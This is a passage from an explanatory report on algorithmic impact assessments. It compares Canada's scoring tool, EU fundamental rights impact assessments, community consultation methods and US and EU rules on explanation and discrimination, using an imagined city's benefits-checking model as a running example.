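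Another 41 questions cover mitigation, or what the department is doing about the risks. They are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, keeping an audit trail, giving reasons and providing a way to appeal.

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its raw score; otherwise, it gets no reduction. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

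The city's raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which puts the model in Level III. If the city earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), it can deduct 15% of 90, or 13.5 points. The score then falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the model drops to Level II.

With 61 mitigation points (79.2%), the city would get no deduction and stay in Level III. One more point for better record-keeping could therefore change the level, although the first 61 have no effect on their own. The deduction can move a project from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between about 86 and 100. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, objects that there is no evidence behind the 80% and 15% figures. It is hard to see why good safeguards should earn the whole deduction at once, or why it should be the same size for every system.

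The level determines which requirements departments must apply under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Projects at Levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last two columns below follow the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
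|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | No | The system or a person | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Yes | The system or a person | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | Yes | A person | Head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Yes | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, including testing, monitoring and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Level I adds little to these. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the tool, rates one system at Level I with a raw score of 30. The system needs no peer review or advance notice to the public, but the department has to publish a general explanation of common results.

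Under these rules, if the city moved from Level III to Level II, it would no longer need an official to make the final decision. The city might have earned some of its mitigation points for safeguards that depend on that official. If it later let the model reject claims alone, it would have to complete a new assessment, because the old one would describe a different system.

The instructions for unknown answers are also a problem. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, it lets a department get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer. If the city couldn't answer questions that account for 5 of its 90 points, its raw score would be 85, or 50%, and the model would be in Level II without any mitigation.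 A more cautious rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the department knows the answer.

Adding up points also lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system with the worst possible answers about its effects on people would get the maximum for both impact and decision. If it had no points in the other four areas, it would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but the example shows how much the total depends on matters such as data and project management.

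### Rating each right separately

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) avoids this by separately rating the impact on each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and social assistance. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers seeking EU funding for projects that use AI. The European Commission's research department issued the note in May 2026 as advice, with a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. The method rates the impact on each right as low, medium, high or very high, and does not turn the result into a number (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

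Mantelero had already led a project to develop and test this approach with the Catalan Data Protection Authority. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) describes four ratings that assessors make for each right.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| Exposure (how much of the identified group could be affected) | Few people | Some | Most | Nearly everyone |
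| Gravity | Minor | Significant | Serious | Serious or even irreversible |
| Effort needed to undo the harm | Little, such as time spent correcting information | Some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health | Impossible to undo |

Assessors combine probability and exposure into a likelihood rating, and gravity and effort into a severity rating. They then combine these into a rating of the overall impact on that right, using a four-by-four grid to look up the result at each stage. Mantelero and colleagues chose four levels partly because people tend to pick the middle of a scale, and a four-level scale has no middle.

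In the imagined city, one harm to the right to non-discrimination is that foreign-born claimants face more wrongful checks. The fairness test found a gap of 10 points on past claims, so the probability of this harm is at least high. The team does not rate it "very high" because results can change in live use, as they did in Amsterdam. If most foreign-born claimants have moved often enough for their address history to raise their scores, exposure is also high, and so is likelihood.

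The exposure rating depends on which group the team uses for comparison. If it compared the same people with all 10,000 claimants, they would be "some" of the group, and exposure would be medium. Mantelero and colleagues say that the group should be the people potentially exposed to the system, not the whole population, but that description fits both all claimants and foreign-born claimants. Foreign-born claimants seem the better choice here because they are the ones who face this harm. The team should record its choice, since a different one could lower the rating without any change to the model.

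Three weeks without income support can mean unpaid rent, so gravity is high. Catching up may mean borrowing at high interest, so effort is high too. The team rates the overall impact on non-discrimination as high.

It then considers two measures. Paying people during the check would reduce gravity and effort to medium, because claimants would still face an intrusive investigation but wouldn't lose income. It would not affect likelihood, since the model would flag the same people. To reduce likelihood, the supplier would have to remove address history and retrain the model. Suppose a new fairness test finds false positive rates of 10% and 8%.

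| | Before the measures | After both measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Medium |
| Exposure | High | Medium |
| Likelihood | High | Medium |
| Gravity | High | Medium |
| Effort | High | Medium |
| Severity | High | Medium |
| Overall impact on non-discrimination | High | Medium |

The team would repeat this for data protection, social assistance and any other right at stake. If the impact on data protection was low, the city could not average it with the high impact on non-discrimination and report "medium". Mantelero and colleagues argue that the law protects each right independently, so a small effect on one does not compensate for a large effect on another.

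Other interests can still outweigh rights, but only after the team has rated the effect on those rights. In one Catalan case involving software that analyses students' learning, the assessors accepted some effect on privacy because of the benefits for education. The city might similarly argue that it has a duty to spend public money correctly, but it would have to make that argument openly, next to a rating that was still "high".

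The method's weakness is its loose categories. Two teams could easily disagree about whether three weeks without money is a "significant" or a "serious" harm. Mantelero and colleagues want assessors to judge gravity by court decisions about the right in question, which helps where such decisions exist. For likelihood, the city could agree in advance that a gap of more than 5 percentage points between false positive rates counts as high.

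The model's developers tested it on real systems in education, staff management, cancer care and support for older people. They report that people with the right background could complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. In each case the organisation's own expert, usually its data protection officer, made a first analysis. A specialist in rights assessments reviewed it, experts from all the participating organisations discussed it, and the organisation then revised it.

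This is good evidence that the method is practical, though it comes from the method's designers and from teams with a specialist available. It doesn't show that the ratings were right, or that another team would have reached the same ones. Nine hours of meetings would also not be enough to run a fairness test and consult claimants, so the city would need to do both beforehand.

The Catalan authority has since turned the method into free software. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that users describe the system, select the rights it affects, enter the four ratings for each, add measures to reduce the risk and then rate the risk that remains. The program runs on the user's computer and produces a report. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters, so a team that enters four low ratings will get a report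 showing low risk, even if those ratings are wrong.

Many organisations already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment and may hope to use it in place of an algorithmic impact assessment. In theory it should cover other rights too, but according to Rijo, Mantelero's 2026 note finds that in practice these assessments give limited attention to anything except data protection. An assessor who works through questions about consent and storage periods may never reach harms such as unpaid rent. The Catalan template therefore combines the two assessments, with a shared description of the project and separate ratings for rights.

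A fundamental rights impact assessment can also become a formality. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* presents a draft questionnaire for the deployers that the AI Act requires to carry one out. In *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), the civil-society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights warn that reducing the assessment to a checklist would be dangerous.

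### Asking the people affected

Canada's questionnaire gives at most 10 of its 77 mitigation points for consultation, so a department can reach the 80% mark without them, since the other 67 points make up 87% of the total. The Catalan method includes questions about which groups to involve, but experts make the ratings. The *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* at Data & Society, a US research institute, instead builds the assessment around conversations with the people a system would affect. It has published a toolkit based on 18 months of pilots.

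An organisation using the toolkit first draws up an outreach plan listing the community groups to contact, then invites them. It holds two sessions with each group. In the first, participants learn what AI is, either over 90 minutes that include a lecture or through a 45-minute exercise with ChatGPT. In the second, they hear about the system under assessment and discuss their hopes, expectations and concerns. The toolkit includes scripts, slides and consent forms in English and Spanish, along with templates for the final report. Data & Society recommends publishing that report and sharing it with the participants.

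The first three pilots covered a computer-vision trial by the city of San José, a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa, and a commercial wellness service in San Francisco. Participants feared that the systems could lead to homeless people being criminalised, retraumatise survivors, or make users dependent on a chatbot. They also questioned whether automation was the right answer to the problem.

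Data & Society concludes that people don't need technical expertise to challenge the premise of a system or anticipate its consequences, but Mantelero and colleagues say that a layperson cannot carry out a rights assessment. The two claims are compatible, because a benefits claimant may know better than any expert what happens when payments stop, while a lawyer knows how courts have treated similar harms.

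The institute also says that technical audits alone would have missed the risks its participants raised. That seems right for these examples, since an error rate would not show that a chatbot's tone could retraumatise someone. But three pilots run by the method's own developers cannot show how often consultation finds new risks, or whether other participants would have raised the same concerns. People who attend two sessions may have more time and confidence than those most at risk. Participants can also be wrong about how common a problem is, so the team should check their concerns against data where it can.

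In the imagined city, the outreach plan might include a tenants' union, a migrants' association and a disability organisation. Suppose a seasonal farm worker explains at the second session that her employer pays her in four large sums a year. The model treats this as irregular income, and the bank statements the official demands will seem to confirm the suspicion. Nobody on the city's team had thought of seasonal workers, and the fairness test had compared claimants by birthplace but not by type of work.

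The testers could then calculate the false positive rate for seasonal workers. If it were 25%, the team would add a harm to its list and might have the model treat seasonal pay differently. Another participant might suggest that the city remind people to report changes in income instead of investigating them. A questionnaire that starts from the model has no obvious place for this suggestion, but the senior official should see the suggestion before signing the contract.

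## Which of these tools does the law require?

Many public bodies and some companies must assess a system's impact, and people who are refused credit or affected by automated decisions can often demand reasons. Few laws require a fairness test, although many forbid the unequal treatment that such a test might reveal. Canada's federal directive comes closest to requiring all three, since departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, test for bias and explain their decisions. None of the laws below sets out how to check that an explanation is faithful to the model.

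| Law | Tool required | Who must act | Publication | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | FRIA | Public bodies, some private deployers | Public bodies: a summary | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation on request | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | None | 2 August 2026, with doubts |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Explanation on request | Organisations that automate decisions | None | Since 2018 |
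| Canada's directive | AIA, bias testing, explanation | Federal departments | AIA results | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and impact assessment | Federal agencies | Summaries of waivers | 3 April 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Risk assessment | Larger businesses | None | 2026, or end of 2027 for older uses |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, human review | Businesses | None | 1 January 2027 |
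| US credit law | Reasons for a refusal | Lenders | None | Since the 1970s |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audit | Employers | Summary of results | July 2023 |

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Some deployers of these systems must complete a FRIA before first use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, these are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and justice as examples of public services. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* notes an exception for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply. An ordinary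 private employer that screens applicants with AI doesn't need a FRIA, even though its system is high-risk.

The imagined city would need one, because the Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. The Act has an exception for systems that do only minor preparatory work, but the supplier couldn't use it for a system that profiles individuals.

A FRIA has six parts, which the city might complete like this.

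| What Article 27 asks for | The city's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model picks claims, payment stops, and an official checks them |
| How long and how often | About 10,000 claims a year for three years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Claimants and their children, especially foreign-born claimants and seasonal workers |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Unpaid rent during a wrongful check, with foreign-born claimants checked more often |
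| How people will oversee the system | An official rules on every flag |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | A fast appeal, and a limit at which the city switches the model off |

None of the six parts requires error rates by group, so the city could write "possible bias against migrants" in the fourth row without measuring it. The city must consider the information the supplier has to provide about the system, so it can at least ask for the supplier's own tests. It may also reuse an earlier assessment "in similar cases", including one by the supplier. That could save a lot of work, but a second city with more seasonal workers would be relying on an assessment of different people.

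The deployer sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them before the deployer starts using the system. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. Banks and insurers don't have to, so their customers may never see any part of the assessment.

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft FRIA template with the same six parts. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and is looking for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online form. A draft explanatory notice covers questions such as who must complete a FRIA and when. Because the template is compulsory, small changes to it could matter more than any of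 the voluntary methods. For instance, adding a box for false positive rates would prompt thousands of deployers to calculate them or report that they hadn't.

The EU has already made it easier to reuse the older data protection assessment in a FRIA. The AI Act's original Article 27 said that a FRIA should "complement" any data protection assessment that already met some of the FRIA's requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lets deployers copy in parts of that assessment or refer to them. This avoids duplication and is reasonable for the description of the system, but it is riskier for the list of harms, because data protection assessments tend to neglect rights other than data protection.

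### The delay to December 2027

Deployers would have needed a FRIA from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, along with most other duties for listed high-risk systems. The regulation's stated reason is that delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules would have made compliance more expensive.

The first reason is weak for FRIAs, because the missing standards mainly cover how providers build and document their systems. A city doesn't need them to work out what happens to a family whose payments stop, though it does need the provider's documentation, which the same regulation delayed. The second reason is stronger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their main contact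 point for the Act by the summer. Elsewhere, a deployer might have had nobody to send its results to.

For systems on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, but private companies have no such deadline. A bank that keeps an old credit-scoring model unchanged may therefore never have to complete a FRIA for it.

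The transition also covers later copies of the same product. If the imagined city's supplier sold its first copy in 2027, the city could apparently buy the same design in 2029 and still wait until August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change, and suppliers will have an incentive to say it doesn't.

### Assessment duties in North America and the Council of Europe

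Canada's directive binds federal departments, which must publish their results. US federal agencies have a similar duty under M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and give people a way to appeal.

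Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Outsiders can see which systems an agency lists and which requirements it waived, but they usually can't judge the quality of its impact assessments, which it doesn't have to publish. The memorandum also dropped its 2024 predecessor's explicit duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Agencies must still obey civil rights law, but the memorandum no longer requires them to measure differences between groups that might violate it.

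California's privacy agency requires larger private businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit or healthcare. They must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, with the goal of restricting or abandoning uses where the risks are greater. The duty began on 1 January 2026 for new uses, and companies have until the end of 2027 to assess older ones. They must send the agency basic information about their assessments, and the full reports if it asks.

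The California rules define automated decision-making as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A company can avoid that part of the rules if a member of staff understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently, so the quality of human review affects whether that part applies. In the earlier invented study, officials who saw the supplier's reasons caught only 30% of mistaken flags, and a regulator might doubt that such officials exercised much judgement of their own.

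The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. In November 2024, its committee on AI adopted a method called HUDERIA. Users first analyse the system's context to decide how much scrutiny it needs, then consult the people it could affect, rate the impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and write a plan to reduce them. The method is not binding. Countries that ratify the Council's AI convention must make sure that such risks are identified and managed, but they may use another method.

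In the example of the imagined city, the legal requirements depend largely on who uses the system. The same model, with the same false positive rates, would need an AIA in a Canadian federal department and an impact assessment in a US federal agency. Neither M-25-21 nor California's privacy rules would cover a US city that bought it.

### Colorado's reversal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete yearly impact assessments and run risk-management programmes. It would also have given developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to apply to decisions made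 from 1 January 2027.

Supporters of the change argued that the old law was too complicated and expensive. Polis had signed it "with reservations" in 2024, warning of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hold back innovation (Ropes & Gray, 2026). All members of a working group he convened supported a narrower framework. Even the original law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

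A federal executive order in December 2025 also criticised Colorado's rule on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming that parts of it violated free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. The agreement also covered any replacement law, so enforcement of the new law could be delayed too.

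Opponents objected that the state had removed the parts meant to prevent harm. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC lists the removed duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC also points out that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the new law. The last objection is fair, but individuals couldn't sue under the 2024 law either.

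Under the new law, a business must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. A notice on its website can be enough. If the technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

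Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the person doing that review must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output, and must not simply default to that output. A business could check the last condition with the kind of user study described earlier, although the law doesn't require one. The right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

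These rights help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they are a poor substitute for an impact assessment when the problem affects a group. A woman who learns that a model helped to reject her cannot tell from her letter whether it wrongly rejects women twice as often as men. Finding that out requires comparing many cases, which the repealed law would have given deployers a reason to do. Colorado's privacy law helps a little. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it requires companies that profile people for important decisions to disclose whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias.

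The new law might not apply to the imagined city at all. The law counts decisions about public benefits as important, but it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology and routine "administrative routing". The city could argue that choosing claims for a check falls under one of these exclusions. The law also applies only to those "doing business in Colorado", which may not describe a city.

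Enforcement is likely to be light at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Rights to an explanation

European data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF.

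The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used and how. Sending someone the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

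This is close to the counterfactual explanations described earlier. The city could not satisfy the ruling by sending a claimant the formula for its three-input model. It might satisfy it by writing, "We would not have flagged you if you had had one address instead of four." The ruling doesn't specify how a company should choose among several true explanations, so the city could still pick one based on something the claimant cannot change.

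Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

This right's main limit is that it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In the imagined city an official makes the final decision, so the right seems not to apply. But the flag also stops the claimant's payments before any official has looked at the claim, and that might well count as an automated decision. In an earlier case, in 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

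Article 86 of the AI Act does not have this limit. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*).

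Scholars and consumer groups disagree about how much this adds. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it remains secondary to the data protection right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 seems valuable where a person makes the final decision, which is common in public services. But its wording covers the system's role, not the logic behind its output. The city could say that a model selected the claim and an official then found a missing payment, without giving the reasons for the score.

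It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned, and Article 86 is not in the sections that the EU delayed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The transition rule may exclude many older systems for longer. A claimant who asked the imagined city for an explanation today could argue that they had a right to one, but that right would be uncertain.

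US credit law is older and more specific. A lender that refuses an application generally has to notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the principal reasons or explain how to get them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it, so that the applicant can dispute mistakes. Under the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The explanation must therefore be faithful, although the commentary prescribes no test for faithfulness.

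The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for factors such as credit history and income with those of people who only just passed, or with those of all applicants.

| | Credit history | Income |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 12 |
| Average of people who just passed | 22 | 20 |
| Shortfall against them | 12 | 8 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 30 |
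| Shortfall against them | 14 | 18 |

The first method gives credit history as the main reason and the second gives income, and both are lawful. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice that lists only "length of employment" can be enough.

Colorado's new law accepts a federal credit notice if it also contains what the state requires, so lenders don't have to send two letters.

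### When unequal results break the law

In US employment law, adverse impact does not by itself make a practice illegal. Courts apply a three-step test that Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial disadvantage for a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

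The invented hiring tool described earlier recommended 40% of Black applicants and 56% of white applicants for a finance job. The ratio of 0.71 would help the applicants at the first stage, but a ratio above or below 0.8 does not decide the case. The employer might answer with evidence that the tool's scores predict performance in that job. The applicants could respond that another version of the model predicts performance equally well with a ratio of 0.9. A fairness test therefore matters most at the first and third stages, and a validity study at the second.

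EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, but sets no numerical threshold. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This protection covers social security as well as jobs. Correct spending is a legitimate aim, but the imagined city would struggle to show that address history was necessary if a model without it found as many errors and cut one group's false positive rate from 18% to 10%, while the other group's stayed at 8%.

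The city's tests may also compare the wrong groups for legal purposes. Jyske Finans, a Danish lender, asked for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination, holding that a person's country of birth is not enough on its own to establish their ethnic origin. A gap between foreign-born and native-born claimants is just as harmful if it doesn't legally count as ethnic discrimination, but claimants who wanted to sue would probably need evidence about ethnic groups.

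The city can now collect such evidence more easily. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The deployer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. But the European Parliament and Council state that the new permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias.

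### The US federal retreat from adverse impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing every law that bans adverse impact, which US lawyers also call disparate impact. He argued in the order that such laws push employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid being sued. Supporters of the laws reply that intent is hard to prove, and that an employer can exclude a group just as effectively by accident. Their argument is especially strong for machine learning, since a model can learn a proxy for race without anyone intending it.

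Agencies acted on the order within months. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on adverse impact, which left the workers who had filed them to go to court themselves. That December the Justice Department removed adverse impact from its rules on discrimination in programmes it funds. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and issued an opinion that disputed the interpretation of employment law behind the four-fifths rule.

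The retreat changes who enforces the law more than it changes the law itself. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the three-stage test is still in the Civil Rights Act, so private lawsuits can continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide collective action to proceed on the claim that Workday's software disadvantages applicants over 40. But private cases are slow and expensive, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to show a gap between groups, which the EEOC could demand from an employer before any lawsuit began.

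Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, don't require a fairness test, but a judge can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. A test that found a ratio of 0.7 could support the defense of an employer that then fixed the tool, but it would be evidence against one that kept using the tool unchanged.

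## Do impact assessments change what is built or used?

An organisation might respond to an impact assessment by stopping the project, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely. These responses matter only if they reduce harm. There is some evidence that assessments start useful discussions and occasionally lead to design changes, but hardly anyone has measured whether they prevent harm.

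### Why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough

An improvement that follows an impact assessment may have other causes. Suppose the imagined city completes an assessment, and a year later its false positive rate for foreign-born claimants has fallen from 18% to 10%. Suppose also that a neighbouring city bought the same model and did no assessment, and its rate fell from 18% to 12% because the supplier released a better version. The assessment then accounts for perhaps 2 of the 8 percentage points that the first city would probably credit to it. Even 2 may be too many, since a city that chooses to do an assessment is probably more careful in other ways.

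Cancelled projects are also hard to interpret. Governments often drop software projects because they run late or cost too much, so the number cancelled after an assessment means little without a comparison to projects that weren't assessed. Some effects also leave no record. For example, a manager who expects an assessment may never propose the worst idea.

No study seems to have compared assessed systems with similar unassessed ones. Watkins and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was little empirical evidence on whether algorithmic impact assessments would work, and most of the evidence since then comes from case studies.

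Researchers could get better evidence from Canada, where projects that score above 25% on the impact assessment need peer review and those below don't. They could compare systems just above that line with systems just below it, though this would test only the effect of peer review. The comparison might also fail because departments score their own projects and few projects may fall near the line.

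### Canada's published assessments

Outsiders can't use an assessment unless it is published. Canada introduced its directive in 2019, but departments had published only 18 assessments by 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The government released its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues counted 409 systems in the register, from 42 departments and agencies.

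These numbers don't show that 391 systems lack a required assessment, because the counts come from different years, the register includes early projects, and the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions. The researchers classed 86% of the systems as internal, but some internal systems may still need an assessment. The imagined city's model would probably count as internal, because only officials use it.

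Nobody seems to know how many assessments are missing. The register describes each system's purpose, users, data and supplier, but the fields the researchers list don't include whether the system has had an assessment. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggests adding links to the assessments that are public. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* calls the register an early version for gathering feedback, so a later version could include these links.

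### Visa applicants and the official assessment

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The model can also approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse applications, and they make the final decision on every one. The department's assessment put the system at Level II, or moderate impact, and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

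In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared this assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and used software to group them by topic. They then closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts.

Many applicants were trying to work out criteria that nobody had explained. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa partly because of insufficient funds, although the friend had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that a second refusal would hurt their future chances. Others compared waiting times or asked whether holding a US visa would help.

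The official documents describe the model as easy to interpret, but this interpretability mainly helps the department and its reviewers. The assessment mentions bias tests by gender but says little about nationality or wealth, which applicants thought were important. The researchers also argue that the assessment's "moderate" rating doesn't reflect the harm of delays, which can make someone lose a job offer or keep a family apart at an important time.

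This is good evidence that the assessment left out things applicants care about, but weak evidence of how the model affects applicants. Officers were responsible for the refusals, and waiting times might have been even longer without the model. People who ask for help on Reddit may also have more difficult cases than most applicants.

The peer review doesn't seem to have changed the type of model. The reviewers, from Canada's National Research Council, recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept its decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, because it was easier to explain. The reviewers did get the department to give its reasons for that choice.

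### Fifteen Dutch pilots

The Dutch government has tried assessments on a wider range of systems. Utrecht University developed a fundamental rights assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. In 2023 the university and a team of government IT specialists guided 15 pilots, whose participants included the tax administration and several cities. A standard pilot consisted of five hours of discussion, usually over two or three days.

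*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that even sceptical participants came to view the process positively. Participants valued hearing from colleagues in other fields and said they better understood why fundamental rights mattered. Some discussions raised ethical problems serious enough for the team to review the case with the people responsible.

The report doesn't say whether any organisation changed or stopped a system after its assessment. The university, which supervised eight of the pilots, did not normally have access to the completed assessments and asked participants about the process instead. Almost all the organisations had already built or started using their systems, and some had not decided what the assessment was for.

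Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations volunteered, so their feedback may have been more positive and their systems less controversial. A waiting list of organisations could have served as a comparison group, but the organisers struggled to find even 15 volunteers.

### NHS images and community workshops

*Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a process that could stop some developers' applications. England's National Health Service (NHS) was planning a collection of medical images that companies and researchers could use to train AI. Applicants would first describe their system's possible harms and how they planned to reduce them. A committee would decide which applications could go forward, and participants in a workshop would then question and judge the possible harms and benefits.

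The applicants would add the workshop's findings to their assessment. The committee would then decide whether to give them the images, and could refuse if the proposed safeguards were inadequate. The completed assessments would be public, and developers would have to update them after major changes to a model.

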